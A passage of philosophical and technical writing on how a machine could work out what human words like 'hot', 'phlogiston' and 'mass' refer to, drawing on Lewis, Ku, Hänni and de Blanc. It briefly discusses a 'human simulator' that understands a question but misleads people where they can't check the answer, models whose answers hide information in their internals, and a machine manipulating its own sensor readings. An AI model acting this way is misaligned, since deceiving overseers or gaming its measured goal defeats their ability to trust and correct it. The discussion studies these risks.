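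Many algorithms might meet this condition, so Ku scores them. According to *New MetaEthical.AI Summary and Q&A at UC Berkeley*, the best algorithm compresses the brain's behaviour into a short description, has coherent probabilities, chooses sensible means to its ends, and explains as much of the brain as possible. These requirements take the place of platitudes about belief and desire, and resemble the Bayesian theory that Lewis expected folk psychology to look like. Suppose the customer blows on the tea. The customer may believe the tea is hot and want to avoid a burn, or believe it is cold and want it colder. Either explanation fits a single puff. Over a lifetime of sips and burns, the cold-tea explanation would need a new and odd desire on almost every occasion, so it would describe the customer's behaviour less briefly and make them look less sensible.

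The machine then works out what the beliefs are about. Ku starts with sensations, which refer to their own occurrence, and builds other meanings from them using logic and causal relations. "Hot" might come to mean, roughly, whatever usually causes a certain sensation. This is one answer to how the O-terms got their meanings, since the construction starts from something that doesn't depend on other words.

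Nobody can run the program on a real brain. One step needs the length of the shortest program that generates some data, which no algorithm can compute in general, although Ku suggests using an approximation. Ku expects the rest to be computable but to take an absurdly long time. When Ku answered readers' questions, about 42% of the procedures had automated tests, mostly the easier ones. Ku also assumes that the world's ontology is given, perhaps by the model the AI has worked out for itself. That makes MetaEthical.AI more useful for defining a correct interpretation than for finding one in a neural network, where nobody can simply read off the causal model.

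### Turning platitudes into a score over features

Hänni learned about the method from a talk by Ku, and in 2023 wrote up a version for neural networks with Ku and other colleagues. Hänni calls the method Ramsification, and describes it as choosing meanings for a theory's new words so that its sentences are wrong in as few cases as possible. Hänni worried that it isn't clear what set of meanings we are choosing from, and that some convoluted meaning nobody intended will probably fit very well. Hänni suggests searching only among the features a network has learned because they are useful for its task. This gives a definite set of candidates and some reason to expect sensible concepts among them.

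In the framework, a concept assigns a value to every input, such as a degree of hotness to every description of an object. We write down a loss function, a score that is very low when we give it the concept's true values. Then we try out features in place of the concept and keep the ones with the lowest score. For the tea, let $h$ be a feature, and let $h(a)$ be its value for object $a$. Three of our platitudes might become

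$$L(h) = \underbrace{\overline{\big(h(a') - h(b')\big)^2}}_{\text{touching}} + \underbrace{\overline{\big(h(a{+}a) - h(a)\big)^2}}_{\text{pouring}} + \underbrace{\overline{\max\big(0,\ 1 - h(c) + h(d)\big)}}_{\text{thermometer}}$$

where the bars indicate averages over many cases. In the touching term, $a'$ and $b'$ are two objects after we leave them in contact. In the pouring term, $a{+}a$ is two identical cups poured together. The thermometer term covers pairs in which the thermometer reads at least ten degrees higher in $c$ than in $d$, and it is zero only if $h$ is higher for $c$ by at least 1.

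Temperature in tens of degrees has a loss of zero. Total thermal energy has a high loss on the pouring term. Without the thermometer term, a feature with the same value for everything would also have a loss of zero. Hänni proposes a search for conserved quantities, such as energy, in a network that predicts how a physical system will change. To avoid the same problem, the search looks for a feature that stays constant over time but varies between randomly chosen situations.

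Twice the temperature also scores zero on this loss, because the platitudes are only about which things are hotter, and doubling doesn't change their order. To give an answer in degrees, we would have to calibrate the feature against some thermometer readings. We can add labelled examples like these to the loss as extra terms, much as Lewis used the stripe on a football shirt to distinguish red from green. Researchers often train a probe, a small classifier that reads a feature off a network's activity, on labelled examples alone. Hänni argues that if a few relations are enough to find a concept, it must be a natural one for the network, whereas a probe that needs thousands of labels gives much weaker evidence of this.

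Sometimes more than one feature fits the relations. Hänni proposes looking for a network's preferences between lotteries by requiring a feature to satisfy the axioms of expected utility, the conditions that a consistent chooser's preferences meet. But the expected value of any quantity satisfies these axioms, so the search might find the expected weight of the prize rather than the network's preferences. Most of the proposals were untested when Hänni published them, the main exception being an earlier search by Burns and colleagues for a feature that represents truth, which Hänni's framework generalises.

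### Machines that already use our words

Language models already answer questions about tea sensibly without being given a list of platitudes. Matthew Barnett's *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023) makes a strong, similar case about human values. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risk, had expected that specifying what people value would be hard. Barnett replied that GPT-4 gives reasonable answers to ethical questions and generally does what people intend instead of what they literally wrote. A model that can do this for values should certainly be able to apply a word like "hot" correctly.

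Some philosophical work supports this position. Piantadosi (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, argues that a concept's meaning comes largely from its relations to other concepts, and that language models probably capture important parts of it. This is close to the idea of a role, and it suggests that training has already given the machine something like our definitions. Mandelkern and Linzen (2024) argue that a model's words may also refer to things in the world, because the text it learns from is historically connected to those things. A model could then talk about elms for the same reason Putnam could.

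*Constituting What Counts* (2026), by contrast, argues that people and AI systems each build a picture of the world from their own situation, and that these pictures don't automatically align. Its argument is philosophical, drawing on Husserl and Heidegger, and it doesn't measure the mismatch it expects. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), Ellie Pavlick thinks the dispute is empirical and that researchers should settle it by studying models' representations. Piantadosi similarly holds that we can't tell what a model's states mean from its design or training data, only from how those states relate to one another. So even on the view most favourable to the machine, we would need a search like Hänni's to confirm that it means what we mean.

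Barnett's argument seems right as practical advice about everyday questions. A modern language model has learned far more about hot things than four platitudes, so replacing it with a table would be silly. But a machine that has learned what a word means may not answer accordingly. Barnett acknowledges that a system that understands our values might lie or stay silent, but argues that GPT-4 is different because it gives its judgements openly.

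Experiments on small models have found gaps between the information inside a model and the answers it gives. *Interpretability without actionability* (2026) tested Qwen 2.5 7B on medical cases written by physicians. The paper reports that a probe almost always ranked hazardous cases above harmless ones (a score of 98.2%, where guessing gives 50%), but that the model's own answers flagged only 45.1% of the hazards. It describes this as a gap of 53 percentage points, but the two figures aren't comparable, because a score can rank cases almost perfectly and still miss half the hazards if the cut-off is badly placed.

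*When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer* (2026) found this kind of failure in a model with 0.6 billion parameters. The model answered "yes" to every question and was right half the time. But it favoured "yes" over "no" by a larger margin when "yes" was correct, and ranking the cases by this margin was correct about 89% of the time. The information was lost only in the last step, because every margin was on the "yes" side. It could still be read from the model's output, so there was no need to look inside the model.

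*Masked by Consensus* (2026) tested whether models have private information about the correctness of their own answers. It compared probes trained on a model's own activity with probes trained on another model's activity, using questions on which the models disagreed. The probes trained on a model's own activity had an advantage of about 5% on factual questions and none on mathematical reasoning. These results confirm that a model can contain information that its answers don't reflect, but they don't suggest that today's models contain a great deal of it.

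The more serious worry is the human simulator, which may understand the word "diamond" perfectly but still goes wrong on questions that people can't check. Friedl and colleagues formalize the argument by proving that a training method with no preference between equally capable systems may produce a simulator, even if the graders make no mistakes until after training. They note that this also applies to systems like Scientist AI that only answer questions.

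A definition specifies what a correct answer would be, even if nobody computes it, though it doesn't solve this training problem. The best move in a chess position is the one that leads to the best result a player can force against any defence. Nobody can calculate this for the opening position, because there are too many continuations. But we still use this standard when we say that a chess program has blundered, and computers have worked out the best moves completely for endgames with a few pieces, so we can check the programs there. Similarly, we could build small artificial worlds where we can calculate what fills a word's role, and check a machine's answers there before trusting it elsewhere.

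*Implications of automated ontology identification* makes a related point about safety guarantees. If a concept has no true boundary, the machine's answers have no fact to match, so we can't guarantee that they're correct. For example, a guarantee that the machine will never wrongly report the diamond as safe presupposes that some situations count as the diamond being safe and others don't. Someone who relies on a language model's understanding of our words still has to assume that such a boundary exists, whether or not they write it down.

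### What the asker would accept on reflection

We could instead define a true answer as one that the asker would accept after learning everything relevant and thinking it over carefully. This definition needs no list of platitudes and no search for an occupant. It also works for people who can't explain what they mean, and it allows for changes of mind.

MetaEthical.AI treats values in this way, simulating how a person's thinking could continue and combining the results. It gives more weight to continuations that better satisfy the person's own standards for making decisions, and to those that don't distort the person's values for unrelated reasons. A reader asked Ku how to tell a distortion from a genuine change, since one person's bias may be another's taste. Ku replied that a distortion is any change in values that doesn't come from satisfying the person's own higher-level standards. So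 this approach needs an account of good reflection, and Ku's requires first finding those standards in the brain.

Using the method this way also requires explaining how the asker learns everything relevant. We can hand the customer a thermometer to check the tea, but more footage from a camera that someone has tampered with won't help the viewer check on the diamond. The machine would have to tell the viewer in ordinary words that the diamond is gone, but deciding whether that statement is true was the original problem. The viewer could avoid relying on the machine's words by exploring the vault with something like the virtual world machine that Chalmers and Jackson imagined. They would then use what they know about diamonds, such as that they are very hard and consist of carbon, to judge whether the object on the pedestal was one. In effect, they would be looking for whatever fills the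 role that this knowledge describes.

The two approaches should therefore usually agree about tea and diamonds, where reflection doesn't change the meaning of the word. They are more likely to differ about words like "fair". If the customer asks whether £4 is a fair price for the tea, the machine's model may contain every relevant fact about wages, rent and other cafés, yet nothing in it may clearly fill the role of fairness. What the customer would accept on reflection might then be the best standard available. By this standard, two customers could receive opposite answers to the same question and both answers could be true, which would be unacceptable for a question about the tea's temperature.

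## When nothing fits the role

Nothing may fit the role of "fair" because people disagree about what fairness requires. A word can also fail this way because the people who use it share a false belief. Nothing fits the role of "phlogiston", for example, which was the name eighteenth-century chemists gave to a substance they believed was in anything that can burn and escaped into the air as the thing burned. They thought that air could absorb only so much of it, which would explain why a candle under a glass jar soon goes out. In fact, burning uses up oxygen from the air, and no substance does what they expected phlogiston to do.

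Lewis discusses this case in *How to Define Theoretical Terms*. Carnap's conditional specifies what "phlogiston" names if something plays the role. If nothing does, the conditional still allows phlogiston to be something, and we would have no hope of finding out what. Lewis thinks we should accept that there is no phlogiston. His rule is that the terms of an unrealized theory name nothing.

Putnam objected that on this sort of account the words of a false theory would be meaningless. Lewis replies that they work like "the moon of Venus". Venus has no moon, but we understand the phrase because we know what it would name if Venus had exactly one. We also know what "phlogiston" would name if the phlogiston theory had been true. A machine could therefore understand a question about phlogiston and still find nothing in its model that the word names.

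### How near is near enough

If we applied this rule strictly, most scientific words would name nothing, because few theories are exactly right. Lewis therefore relaxes it. Suppose the detective says that Y went to the attic at 11:17, when it was really 11:37. No three people fit the story as told, but exactly one triple fits once we correct the time, so "X" still names Plum. In general, T-terms name the members of the nearest realization, provided that it is near enough and no other is equally near.

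Lewis says that near-realization is easy to understand but hard to analyse, and the detective's slip shows why. The story continues "Seventeen minutes later, X met Z in the billiard room," so the wrong time for the attic also puts this meeting at 11:34 instead of 11:54. We could count two errors, because two clues are false, or one, because correcting the attic time fixes both.

Lewis's 1970 paper suggests a way to avoid measuring each time how nearly something fits the original theory. We look for a weaker theory that is true of exactly those things that come near enough to fitting the original, and let it define the terms. The weaker story might say only that Y went to the attic late on Tuesday evening. The exact time is then a further claim about Y, which can be false without affecting who Y is. But someone still has to decide how much to weaken the story.

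By 1994, Lewis was describing the matter in terms of what deserves a name. An analysis may show what it would take to deserve a name perfectly, but something that falls short may still deserve it well enough. How well is well enough is vague, and his borderline case is "dephlogisticated air", the chemist Joseph Priestley's name for a gas he had produced. Four of Priestley's beliefs about it were roughly these:

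1. You can collect it by heating a red powder made from mercury.
2. A candle burns better in it than in ordinary air.
3. A mouse in a closed vessel lives longer in it than in ordinary air.
4. It is air from which the phlogiston has gone.

Oxygen fits the first three beliefs but not the last. That is a good score by a simple count, but the last belief is the one the name expresses. Lewis supposes that there is no fact about whether the phrase refers to oxygen or to nothing. This seems an exception to Papineau's point that an imprecise definition doesn't normally affect what a word refers to.

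Bishop and Stich (1998), in *The Flight to Reference*, describe Philip Kitcher's view that the reference of Priestley's phrase "dephlogisticated air" varied with the occasion. On this view, Priestley was referring to oxygen when he meant the gas that he and his mice had just been breathing, but to nothing when he meant whatever is left after we remove from air the substance that burning gives off. A machine could also use the occasion to work out what a speaker is referring to. If a person points at a flask and asks whether the dephlogisticated air in it will keep a mouse alive, they are probably asking about the gas in the flask, whatever it is.

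### Answering a question about nothing

Suppose someone asks, "Does charcoal contain phlogiston?" The possible answers are "Charcoal contains phlogiston" and its negation. Philosophers have treated such statements in several ways.

Bertrand Russell would read "phlogiston" as short for a description, so "Charcoal contains phlogiston" would mean "Exactly one substance plays the phlogiston role, and charcoal contains it." This is false because no substance plays the role. The negation, "Charcoal doesn't contain phlogiston", is ambiguous. It is true if it means "It is not the case that exactly one substance plays the role and charcoal contains it", and false if it means "Exactly one substance plays the role, and charcoal doesn't contain it."

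Gottlob Frege and P. F. Strawson held that a simple statement with an empty name is neither true nor false, and neither is its negation. In Dana Scott's logic, which Lewis adopted, every such statement is true or false, depending on its other words. Lewis adds that we may stipulate that all simple statements with empty names are false.

| Treatment | "Charcoal contains phlogiston" | "Charcoal doesn't contain phlogiston" |
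|---|---|---|
| Russell | false | true on one reading, false on the other |
| Frege and Strawson | neither | neither |
| Scott, with Lewis's optional stipulation | false | true |

Lewis chose Scott's logic because it keeps his definitions true when their terms name nothing. On Russell's treatment, "Phlogiston is the substance that plays such-and-such a role" would be false, and on Frege and Strawson's it would be neither true nor false.

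A machine that followed Scott would answer no. That is correct in his logic, but it could easily mislead, since the asker might conclude that the phlogiston must be in something else, such as oil. A machine that followed Frege and Strawson would have no answer. Scientist AI accepts only statements that are either true or false, so on their account it should reject the question. But nobody could tell from the wording that the question should be rejected, because it takes chemistry to discover that "phlogiston" refers to nothing.

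Russell's treatment offers something useful to a machine that answers with probabilities. Let $E$ be the claim that exactly one substance plays the role, and $C$ the claim that charcoal contains it. If we take the negation in the sense that assumes the substance exists, then

$$P(E \wedge C) + P(E \wedge \neg C) = P(E)$$

If a machine gave these two statements probabilities of 0.15 and 0.05, there would be an 80% chance that nothing fits the role. Reporting only "probably no" would hide this. The machine should instead give the probability that something fits the role, and then the probability of each answer if something does.

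For phlogiston, $P(E)$ is practically zero, and the most helpful reply corrects the mistake: "No substance escapes from things when they burn in the way you have in mind. Charcoal burns by combining with oxygen from the air." The first sentence denies the Ramsey sentence, so it uses only words the asker already understood. The machine can also explain what went wrong, because scoring the candidates has shown which beliefs fail. In the borderline case too, the machine can report that a candle will burn better in Priestley's gas, and that the gas isn't air with something removed, without deciding whether "dephlogisticated air" refers to it.

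### Terms that fail together

When we define several words together from one theory, a serious mistake in the theory can mean that none of them names anything. The phlogiston chemists thought that a metal consisted of phlogiston and a powder called calx, which remained when roasting drove the phlogiston out. If we define "phlogiston" and "calx" together from the whole theory, neither word names anything, even though calx was a real powder that these chemists could have shown us.

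Lewis accepts that, in this way, either all our words for mental states name something or none do. He considered treating as compulsory the claim that nobody believes they are in pain without being in pain, but this has an unwelcome consequence. Suppose the state that normally plays the role of the belief that one is in pain occurred in someone without the state that normally plays the role of pain. Their states would no longer fit common beliefs about the mind, so they would have no mental states at all, rather than just a mistaken belief about being in pain.

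One remedy is to define a word from a smaller theory. "Calx is the powder left when you roast a metal" doesn't mention phlogiston, and it picks out what chemists now call metal oxides. We can then treat "calx" as an O-term when we define "phlogiston", so a mistake about phlogiston can't affect it. But a smaller theory rules out fewer rival candidates for what the word refers to. Lewis's cluster requires only most of the beliefs to hold, which also helps, but if too many are false, all the words still fail to refer.

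### Missing, or different from what we thought

Saying that phlogiston doesn't exist seems natural. But the scientists who found that Dalton's atoms have parts concluded only that atoms are different from what people had thought. Stephen Stich came to doubt that anything settles which of these we should say. The dispute that led him to this concerned beliefs and desires. Cohnitz (2007), in *What is Wrong with Arguments from Reference?*, reconstructs an argument that they don't exist, which Stich had once found convincing:

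1. "Belief" and "desire" are theoretical terms of folk psychology.
2. Folk psychology is so badly mistaken that nothing comes close to fitting it.
3. The theoretical terms of a seriously mistaken theory name nothing.
4. Therefore, beliefs and desires don't exist.

The third premise comes from Lewis, and William Lycan rejected it. Lycan held that "belief" refers to a kind of thing we don't yet fully understand, much as "water" did before chemistry, and that beliefs may have only a few of the properties we think they have. So someone could agree that folk psychology is badly wrong and still hold that there are beliefs.

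In *Do True Believers Exist?*, Stich points out that if a few mistakes in a theory were enough to keep its terms from referring to anything, probably nothing we now believe in would exist, since every current theory is likely to contain some. But if mistakes hardly mattered, we could say that phlogiston exists and is oxygen. Stich had once expected the right theory of reference to lie somewhere in between, but he came to think that when a theory is seriously wrong, there is generally no answer to whether its terms refer.

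Stich's evidence was that people become unsure about such cases. He suggests starting with a theory we accept, imagining that its claims turn out to be false one after another, and asking at each step whether its main term still refers to anything. In his experience, most people who try this eventually have no clear opinion. He later described a small pilot study in *Deconstructing the Mind* (1996), which Cohnitz quotes. Participants read what Democritus said about atoms, or Mendel about genes, along with what modern science says, and judged whether both referred to the same things. After about a hundred responses, Stich could find no pattern and dropped the project.

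Stich also argued that even a settled answer wouldn't matter much. Words can be paired with things in many ways, and ours stands out only because our intuitions happen to favour it. If "belief" names nothing under our pairing, it will name something under a slightly different one.

Cohnitz replies that there is nothing wrong in principle with drawing conclusions about existence from a theory of reference, and that Stich misread the philosophers he was criticising. Another response is that the pilot study found disagreement because the words are ambiguous. Nichols, Pinillos and Mallon argue in *Ambiguous Reference* that a word for a natural kind sometimes refers to whatever fits a description and sometimes to whatever it was first used to name, depending on the conversation. *Testing the Reference of Biological Kind Terms* (2021) reports experiments on how people use such words, rather than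 their opinions about what the words refer to, and concludes that no single theory of reference fits all natural kind terms. If so, we should expect people to disagree about Democritus, and a machine would have to work out which reading the person asking has in mind.

A machine that answers in full sentences can avoid much of this dispute. Lycan and his opponents could agree about everything that happens in the brain, and about which common beliefs those facts contradict. A machine could report all of this and leave open only whether the word "belief" still applies. It can't avoid that question if it has to answer just yes or no, or if its goal is defined using the word.

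### Carrying a goal from an old model to a new one

Suppose a machine's programmers want it to keep a region at a certain temperature, and they define this goal by the movements of atoms in classical physics. If the machine then adopts a quantum model in which atoms aren't basic, and may not appear at all, it no longer has a clear way to evaluate its actions. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, calls this an ontological crisis. The programmers could avoid it by defining the goal through the machine's sensor readings, which stay the same when the model changes. But the readings are only a stand-in for what the programmers care about, and the machine might manipulate them.

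De Blanc's method applies to models with a finite number of hidden states. For each action $x$, a table $T^x$ gives the probabilities of moving from one state to another, and a second table $A$ gives the probability of each sensor reading in each state. The old and new models share the same actions and readings. We look for a translation $\phi$ from new states to old ones and a translation $\psi$ back. A new state may correspond to several old states with different probabilities.

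The translations should let either model stand in for the other. To predict what an action will do in the new model, we should be able to translate the current state into the old model, apply the action there, and translate the result back. De Blanc chooses the $\phi$ and $\psi$ that make the total error as small as possible:

$$\sum_x \big[ D(T_1^x \,\|\, \psi T_0^x \phi) + D(T_0^x \,\|\, \phi T_1^x \psi) \big] + D(A_1 \,\|\, A_0 \phi) + D(A_0 \,\|\, A_1 \psi)$$

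The subscripts 0 and 1 stand for the old and new models, and $D$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how badly one set of probabilities approximates another.

In de Blanc's example, a machine believes that it is in a corridor with four positions. It can move left or right, and can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. Then it learns that the corridor has five positions. De Blanc's program searched for translations from random starting points, and the first row below shows the best result of ten runs. To find the value of a new position, we average the values of the old positions it corresponds to. We added the last row, which gives the result for a different goal.

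| New position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old position it corresponds to | 1 | 2 | 2 or 3, about equally | 3 | 4 |
| Value if the goal was the right end (old position 4) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Value if the goal was old position 2 | 0 | 1 | about 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

The machine still heads for the right end, as we want. With the other goal, it gets about half the value for standing in the middle, which is a reasonable way to treat an imperfect match.

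This method resembles Lewis's in that the actions and sensor readings work like O-terms, and the translation depends on how states relate to these and to one another, whatever their labels. But de Blanc matches whole states instead of looking for what each word names, so the method might work even when a word names nothing. Suppose a machine's goal is to keep the air in a room free of phlogiston. In its old model, air full of phlogiston puts out candles and suffocates mice. In its new model, air short of oxygen does these things. A good translation would probably pair these states, so the machine would open a window.

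A question about whether the air is full of phlogiston would translate in the same way, although "How much does the phlogiston weigh?" would have no sensible counterpart. The search would still return its best translation, however poor, because de Blanc sets no limit on how large the error may be. Someone would have to add a limit, and so again decide how near is near enough. De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says it isn't practical for large models.

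### Rescuing a concept

Eliezer Yudkowsky's idea of rescuing a concept gives a general rule for such cases. Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function* imagines people who value warmth for its own sake and then learn that heat is the disordered motion of particles. They could decide that there is no real warmth and stop caring about it, or decide that warmth was particle motion all along and go on valuing it. Arbital recommends the second response by default, on the principle that when something we value turns out to consist of something else, we should feel about the parts as we felt about the whole.

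Arbital acknowledges that consistency doesn't require this rescue, since a person who gave up all feeling for warmth would be just as coherent. The argument for rescue is meant for people who haven't decided. It can help them to ask what they would have valued if they had grown up knowing the truth and nobody had suggested it was upsetting. On this view, saying "There is no such thing as heat" is more a decision about what to value than a discovery, which fits Stich's suspicion that the facts alone don't settle such questions.

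Heat is an easy case, because particle motion does nearly everything that people expect of heat. Free will, which Arbital also discusses, is harder, because people may have expectations of it that nothing could meet. Some concepts should be abandoned. A village that wants to punish witches could learn that nobody casts spells, but that some women have a reputation for doing so. These women fit several of the village's beliefs about witches, and are in a sense the nearest occupants of the role. But nobody should transfer the goal to them or tell a villager that one of them is a witch, because they don't cast spells, and the belief that witches do was supposed to justify the punishment.

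This suggests a better test of nearness than counting beliefs. An occupant is near enough for a particular question if it fits the beliefs the asker will rely on when acting on the answer. Oxygen is near enough if Priestley wants to keep a mouse alive, but not if he wants to extract phlogiston from the air.

### Concepts that only the machine has

In the cases so far, a human word has had no counterpart in the machine's model. Cappelen and Dever (2024), in *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics*, consider the reverse, in which a machine has concepts that match none of ours. They imagine a community whose members are dying younger for no known reason. An AI system searches medical records, weather data, traffic records and other data, and identifies a crucial factor in the deaths. It lists some hospital patients, a flock of migrating birds and a recent high-pressure system as instances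 of the factor. The factor may be an unknown disease, which would only need a name. Or it may cut across categories such as disease and violence, and we would struggle even to work out what sort of thing it was.

Translation won't help if we have no matching concept. Cappelen and Dever propose two alternatives. Bridging means finding a human concept that is close to the machine's or partly overlaps with it. Integration means adopting the machine's concept as our own. We would learn almost nothing about a feature by defining a new word, "gloobish", as "having the feature that the AI system picks out when its red light flashes". Cappelen and Dever would prefer the word to mean the feature itself, as "elm" means elms even for people who rely on experts to identify them. They aren't sure that people can defer to a machine in this way, because deferring may involve treating it as having knowledge.

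Lewis's method can introduce the word in a way that tells us more than the red light does. The machine could tell a story, as the detective did: "There is a factor, G, that was present in these patients and these birds, that spreads under high pressure, and that shortens the lives of people exposed to it." We would understand "G" through its role, as bakers understood "leaven", and could ask where G is now and how to avoid it. This works only if our old words are rich enough to single G out and G is the kind of thing a name can stand for.

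Cappelen and Dever's other example violates the second condition. An AI system that makes maps might keep redesigning its methods until its maps contained nothing like names or descriptions and mixed spatial, temporal and political relations in a single scheme. We would then have no sentences to turn into a story. But we could still ask our own questions about the places on the map, and the machine could answer them if some pattern in its maps played the roles of our words.

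Cappelen and Dever argue only that such machines are possible. They add that a machine could be like this and still speak fluent English, using our words to express contents of its own. This matters for safety rules as well as for answers, because a rule against injuring people works only if something in the machine's model corresponds to injury. If nothing does, Cappelen and Dever suggest looking for a machine concept that depends on facts about whether people's lives go well, or that serves the same purpose for the machine as "injury" does for us.

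## When several things fit the role

Venus has no moon, so "the moon of Venus" names nothing. Mars has two, Phobos and Deimos, and it is less obvious what "the moon of Mars" names. The same question arises for any word we define by its role if two things fill that role.

When two things fit the role, Carnap held that the word names one of them, although nobody can say which. Lewis held in 1970 that the word names nothing and that the theory introducing it is false. But by 1994 he thought it might be better, "sometimes or always", to call the word ambiguous in reference, and he leaned the same way about "the moon of Mars".

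### Why Lewis expected a single occupant

*How to Define Theoretical Terms* objects to Carnap's answer because it makes the choice between the occupants arbitrary. People who use the words of a true theory feel they understand them, and they never picked one meaning at random from several. But Lewis didn't much like saying that the words name nothing, either. He thought both answers came too close to treating a theory as a calculating device whose words don't refer to anything.

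Lewis decided between them by asking whether theorists can reasonably hope that their theories will have only one realization. If they can, we can call a theory with several realizations false, but otherwise we would be calling good theories false. He knew of nothing in how scientists propose theories to suggest that they don't hope for a single realization, and he knew of no good reason why they shouldn't.

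Winnie's proof that scientific theories always have several realizations doesn't seem to give such a reason since, as we saw, most of those realizations depend on letting O-terms change their meaning.

Another reason to doubt that a theory has only one realization is that we can always explain its words better by adding to it, so each addition seems to remove some realizations without ever leaving just one. Lewis replied that an addition may remove only the risk of several realizations, not any actual ones. Suppose the detective's story already fits only Plum, Peacock and Mustard, and we add that X is left-handed, as Plum is. The new clue excludes nobody who fitted the story before, but it would have excluded a right-handed Green if he had been in the billiard room too.

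We can't accept both Carnap's answer and Lewis's 1970 answer. If several triples fit the story, Carnap's conditional implies that "X" names somebody, and Lewis's rule implies that it names nobody. Anyone who accepted both would have to conclude, just from what the words mean, that at most one triple fits.

Lewis said that if an audience couldn't decide whether a second fitting triple made the story false, his answer and Carnap's would be rival proposals for tidying up the language. His would give the words full definitions, while Carnap's would let us keep theories that have several realizations. In 1970 Lewis saw no need to keep such theories. His later answer, an idea he credits to the philosopher Hartry Field, lets us keep them without choosing arbitrarily among their realizations.

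Some apparent cases of double occupancy disappear when we describe the occupant differently. Lewis imagines two mechanical calculators of the same design. When they add a column of numbers, the amount to carry goes into a register selected by a switch. If the switches are in different positions, register A seems to play a certain role in one calculator and register B seems to play it in the other. But in both calculators the role belongs to whichever register the switch selects. A machine that finds two occupants should first look for a description like this that covers both.

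### The mass of a fast particle

Field's best-known example, from 1973, is "mass" as physicists used it before Einstein. They believed that a body's momentum is its mass times its velocity, and that its mass stays the same however fast it moves. In relativity no single quantity fits both beliefs. Rest mass, also called proper mass, stays the same at every speed. Relativistic mass gives the momentum when we multiply it by the velocity, but it grows as the body speeds up. If $m$ is the rest mass, $v$ the speed and $c$ the speed of light, the relativistic mass is

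$$M = \frac{m}{\sqrt{1 - v^2/c^2}}$$

According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Field held that the Newtonians' word doesn't definitely refer to either quantity, but "partially" refers to both.

A particle moving at 0.8 of the speed of light has a relativistic mass of $1/\sqrt{1 - 0.8^2} = 1/0.6 \approx 1.67$ times its rest mass. A Newtonian might ask three questions about the particle.

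| Question | If "mass" names rest mass (1.00 times $m$) | If "mass" names relativistic mass (1.67 times $m$) |
|---|---|---|
| Is its mass above half the rest value? | yes | yes |
| Is its mass above 1.2 times the rest value? | no | yes |
| Is its mass above twice the rest value? | no | no |

At everyday speeds, relativistic mass and rest mass are almost equal. A 400-tonne train travelling at 300 km/h has a relativistic mass about 0.015 milligrams greater than its rest mass. Newtonians could not have noticed the difference by weighing or pushing things, so they had no reason to decide which quantity "mass" meant. This illustrates Papineau's point that an imprecise definition usually does no harm.

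The table's answers depend on which candidates it lists. Petkov notes in *On Relativistic Mass* that Einstein's 1905 paper defined two relativistic masses, longitudinal and transverse. The longitudinal one applies to a push in the direction of travel, and at 0.8 of the speed of light it is $(1/0.6)^3 \approx 4.63$ times the rest mass. If we add it to the table, the answer to the last question is no longer "no" for every candidate. Einstein later avoided the idea and wrote that it is not proper to speak of the relativistic mass of a moving body. Most physicists now use "mass" for rest mass, so if one of them asks whether the particle's mass is above 1.2 times the rest value, the answer is no.

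Thomas Kuhn went further than Field and argued that the reference of "mass" changed when physicists moved from Newton's theory to Einstein's, a claim that *Meaning spaces* discusses. If he was right, neither column of the table answers the Newtonian's question. This conclusion seems too strong, because both columns match nearly everything a Newtonian ever measured.

### When to answer and when to ask

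The three views of a doubly filled role lead to different replies about the particle. On Lewis's 1970 view "mass" names nothing, so the machine would have to answer no to every question in the table or say that there is no such thing as mass. Either reply would mislead a Newtonian, who is right about almost everything to do with mass. On Carnap's view the word names one of the two quantities. The machine can say yes to the question about half the rest value, since that is correct whichever quantity the word names. The question about 1.2 times also has a correct answer, but nobody could discover it. On Lewis's 1994 view the machine can also say yes to the question about half, but the question about 1.2 times is really two questions with different answers.

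Carnap's view and Lewis's later one therefore support the same rule:

- If the answer is the same for every occupant, give it and don't mention the ambiguity.
- If the answers differ, give each one along with a description of its occupant in words the asker already understands, or ask which occupant they mean.

The Newtonian who asks about 1.2 times would hear, "Yes, if you mean the quantity you multiply by velocity to get momentum. No, if you mean the quantity that stays the same at every speed." Spelling out the readings works well when there are only two or three. If there are many, it is shorter to ask which one the person means. Sometimes the person's purpose shows which reading they need. Someone who wants to know how strong a magnet must be to bend the particle's path needs its momentum, and so its relativistic mass.

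To apply the rule, we have to keep to one reading throughout a statement. One example is the Newtonian claim that momentum is mass times velocity and mass doesn't change with speed. Each half is true on a different reading of "mass", but the whole claim is false on both, so the machine should reject it.

When we define several words together, each reading is a whole list of occupants. The earlier story "X loves Y" had three realizations: (Plum, Peacock), (Green, White) and (Green, Scarlet). The answer to "Does X love Y?" is yes on all three. If the machine took Plum from one list and White from another, it would wrongly find a reading on which X doesn't love Y.

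A machine that answers with probabilities should keep the readings separate as well. Suppose it gives a 99% probability that the particle's relativistic mass is above 1.2 times the rest value, and a 1% probability that its rest mass is. Averaging the two readings with equal weight would give 50%. The asker would think the machine had no information about the particle, when it had the speed and both masses. This is a weakness in the semantic coverage condition that Bengio, Richardson and colleagues rely on, because the condition requires only that doubt about meaning show up as uncertainty in the answer.

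In a detailed enough model, nearly every word has several candidates. *The Revenge of Moral Twin Earth* (2023) gives the example of a cat and the same cat with some particles missing from its tail, which are equally good candidates for "the cat". A model of every molecule contains an enormous number of others. Under the rule, this is mostly harmless, because the candidates usually agree. All of them are asleep or none is, so the machine can say whether the cat is asleep. The answer depends on the candidate only for questions like "Exactly how many atoms does the cat contain?", and the machine can reply to those with a range.

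Vague words work similarly. Lewis points out that there is no sharp line between simmering and boiling. He adds that when a crude classification of someone's state of mind gives no definite answer, a subtler one will. There may be no fact about whether you love someone, but it is definite that your feelings are mixed in a particular way. The machine can report those mixed feelings, or how many bubbles are rising in the pan.

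### Occupants that nobody would think of

The rule works for cats because the candidates are so alike, but the candidates for "pain" may not be. Lewis defined pain by what *typically* causes it and what it typically causes in a population, so a paralysed person who can't wince can still be in pain. Elliott, in *Of Mice and Madmen*, argues that this definition allows far too many occupants of the role, because one person hardly affects what is typical of a large group. He calculates that replacing a resident of Los Angeles with someone two feet taller would raise the average height of its four million people by about 150 nanometres.

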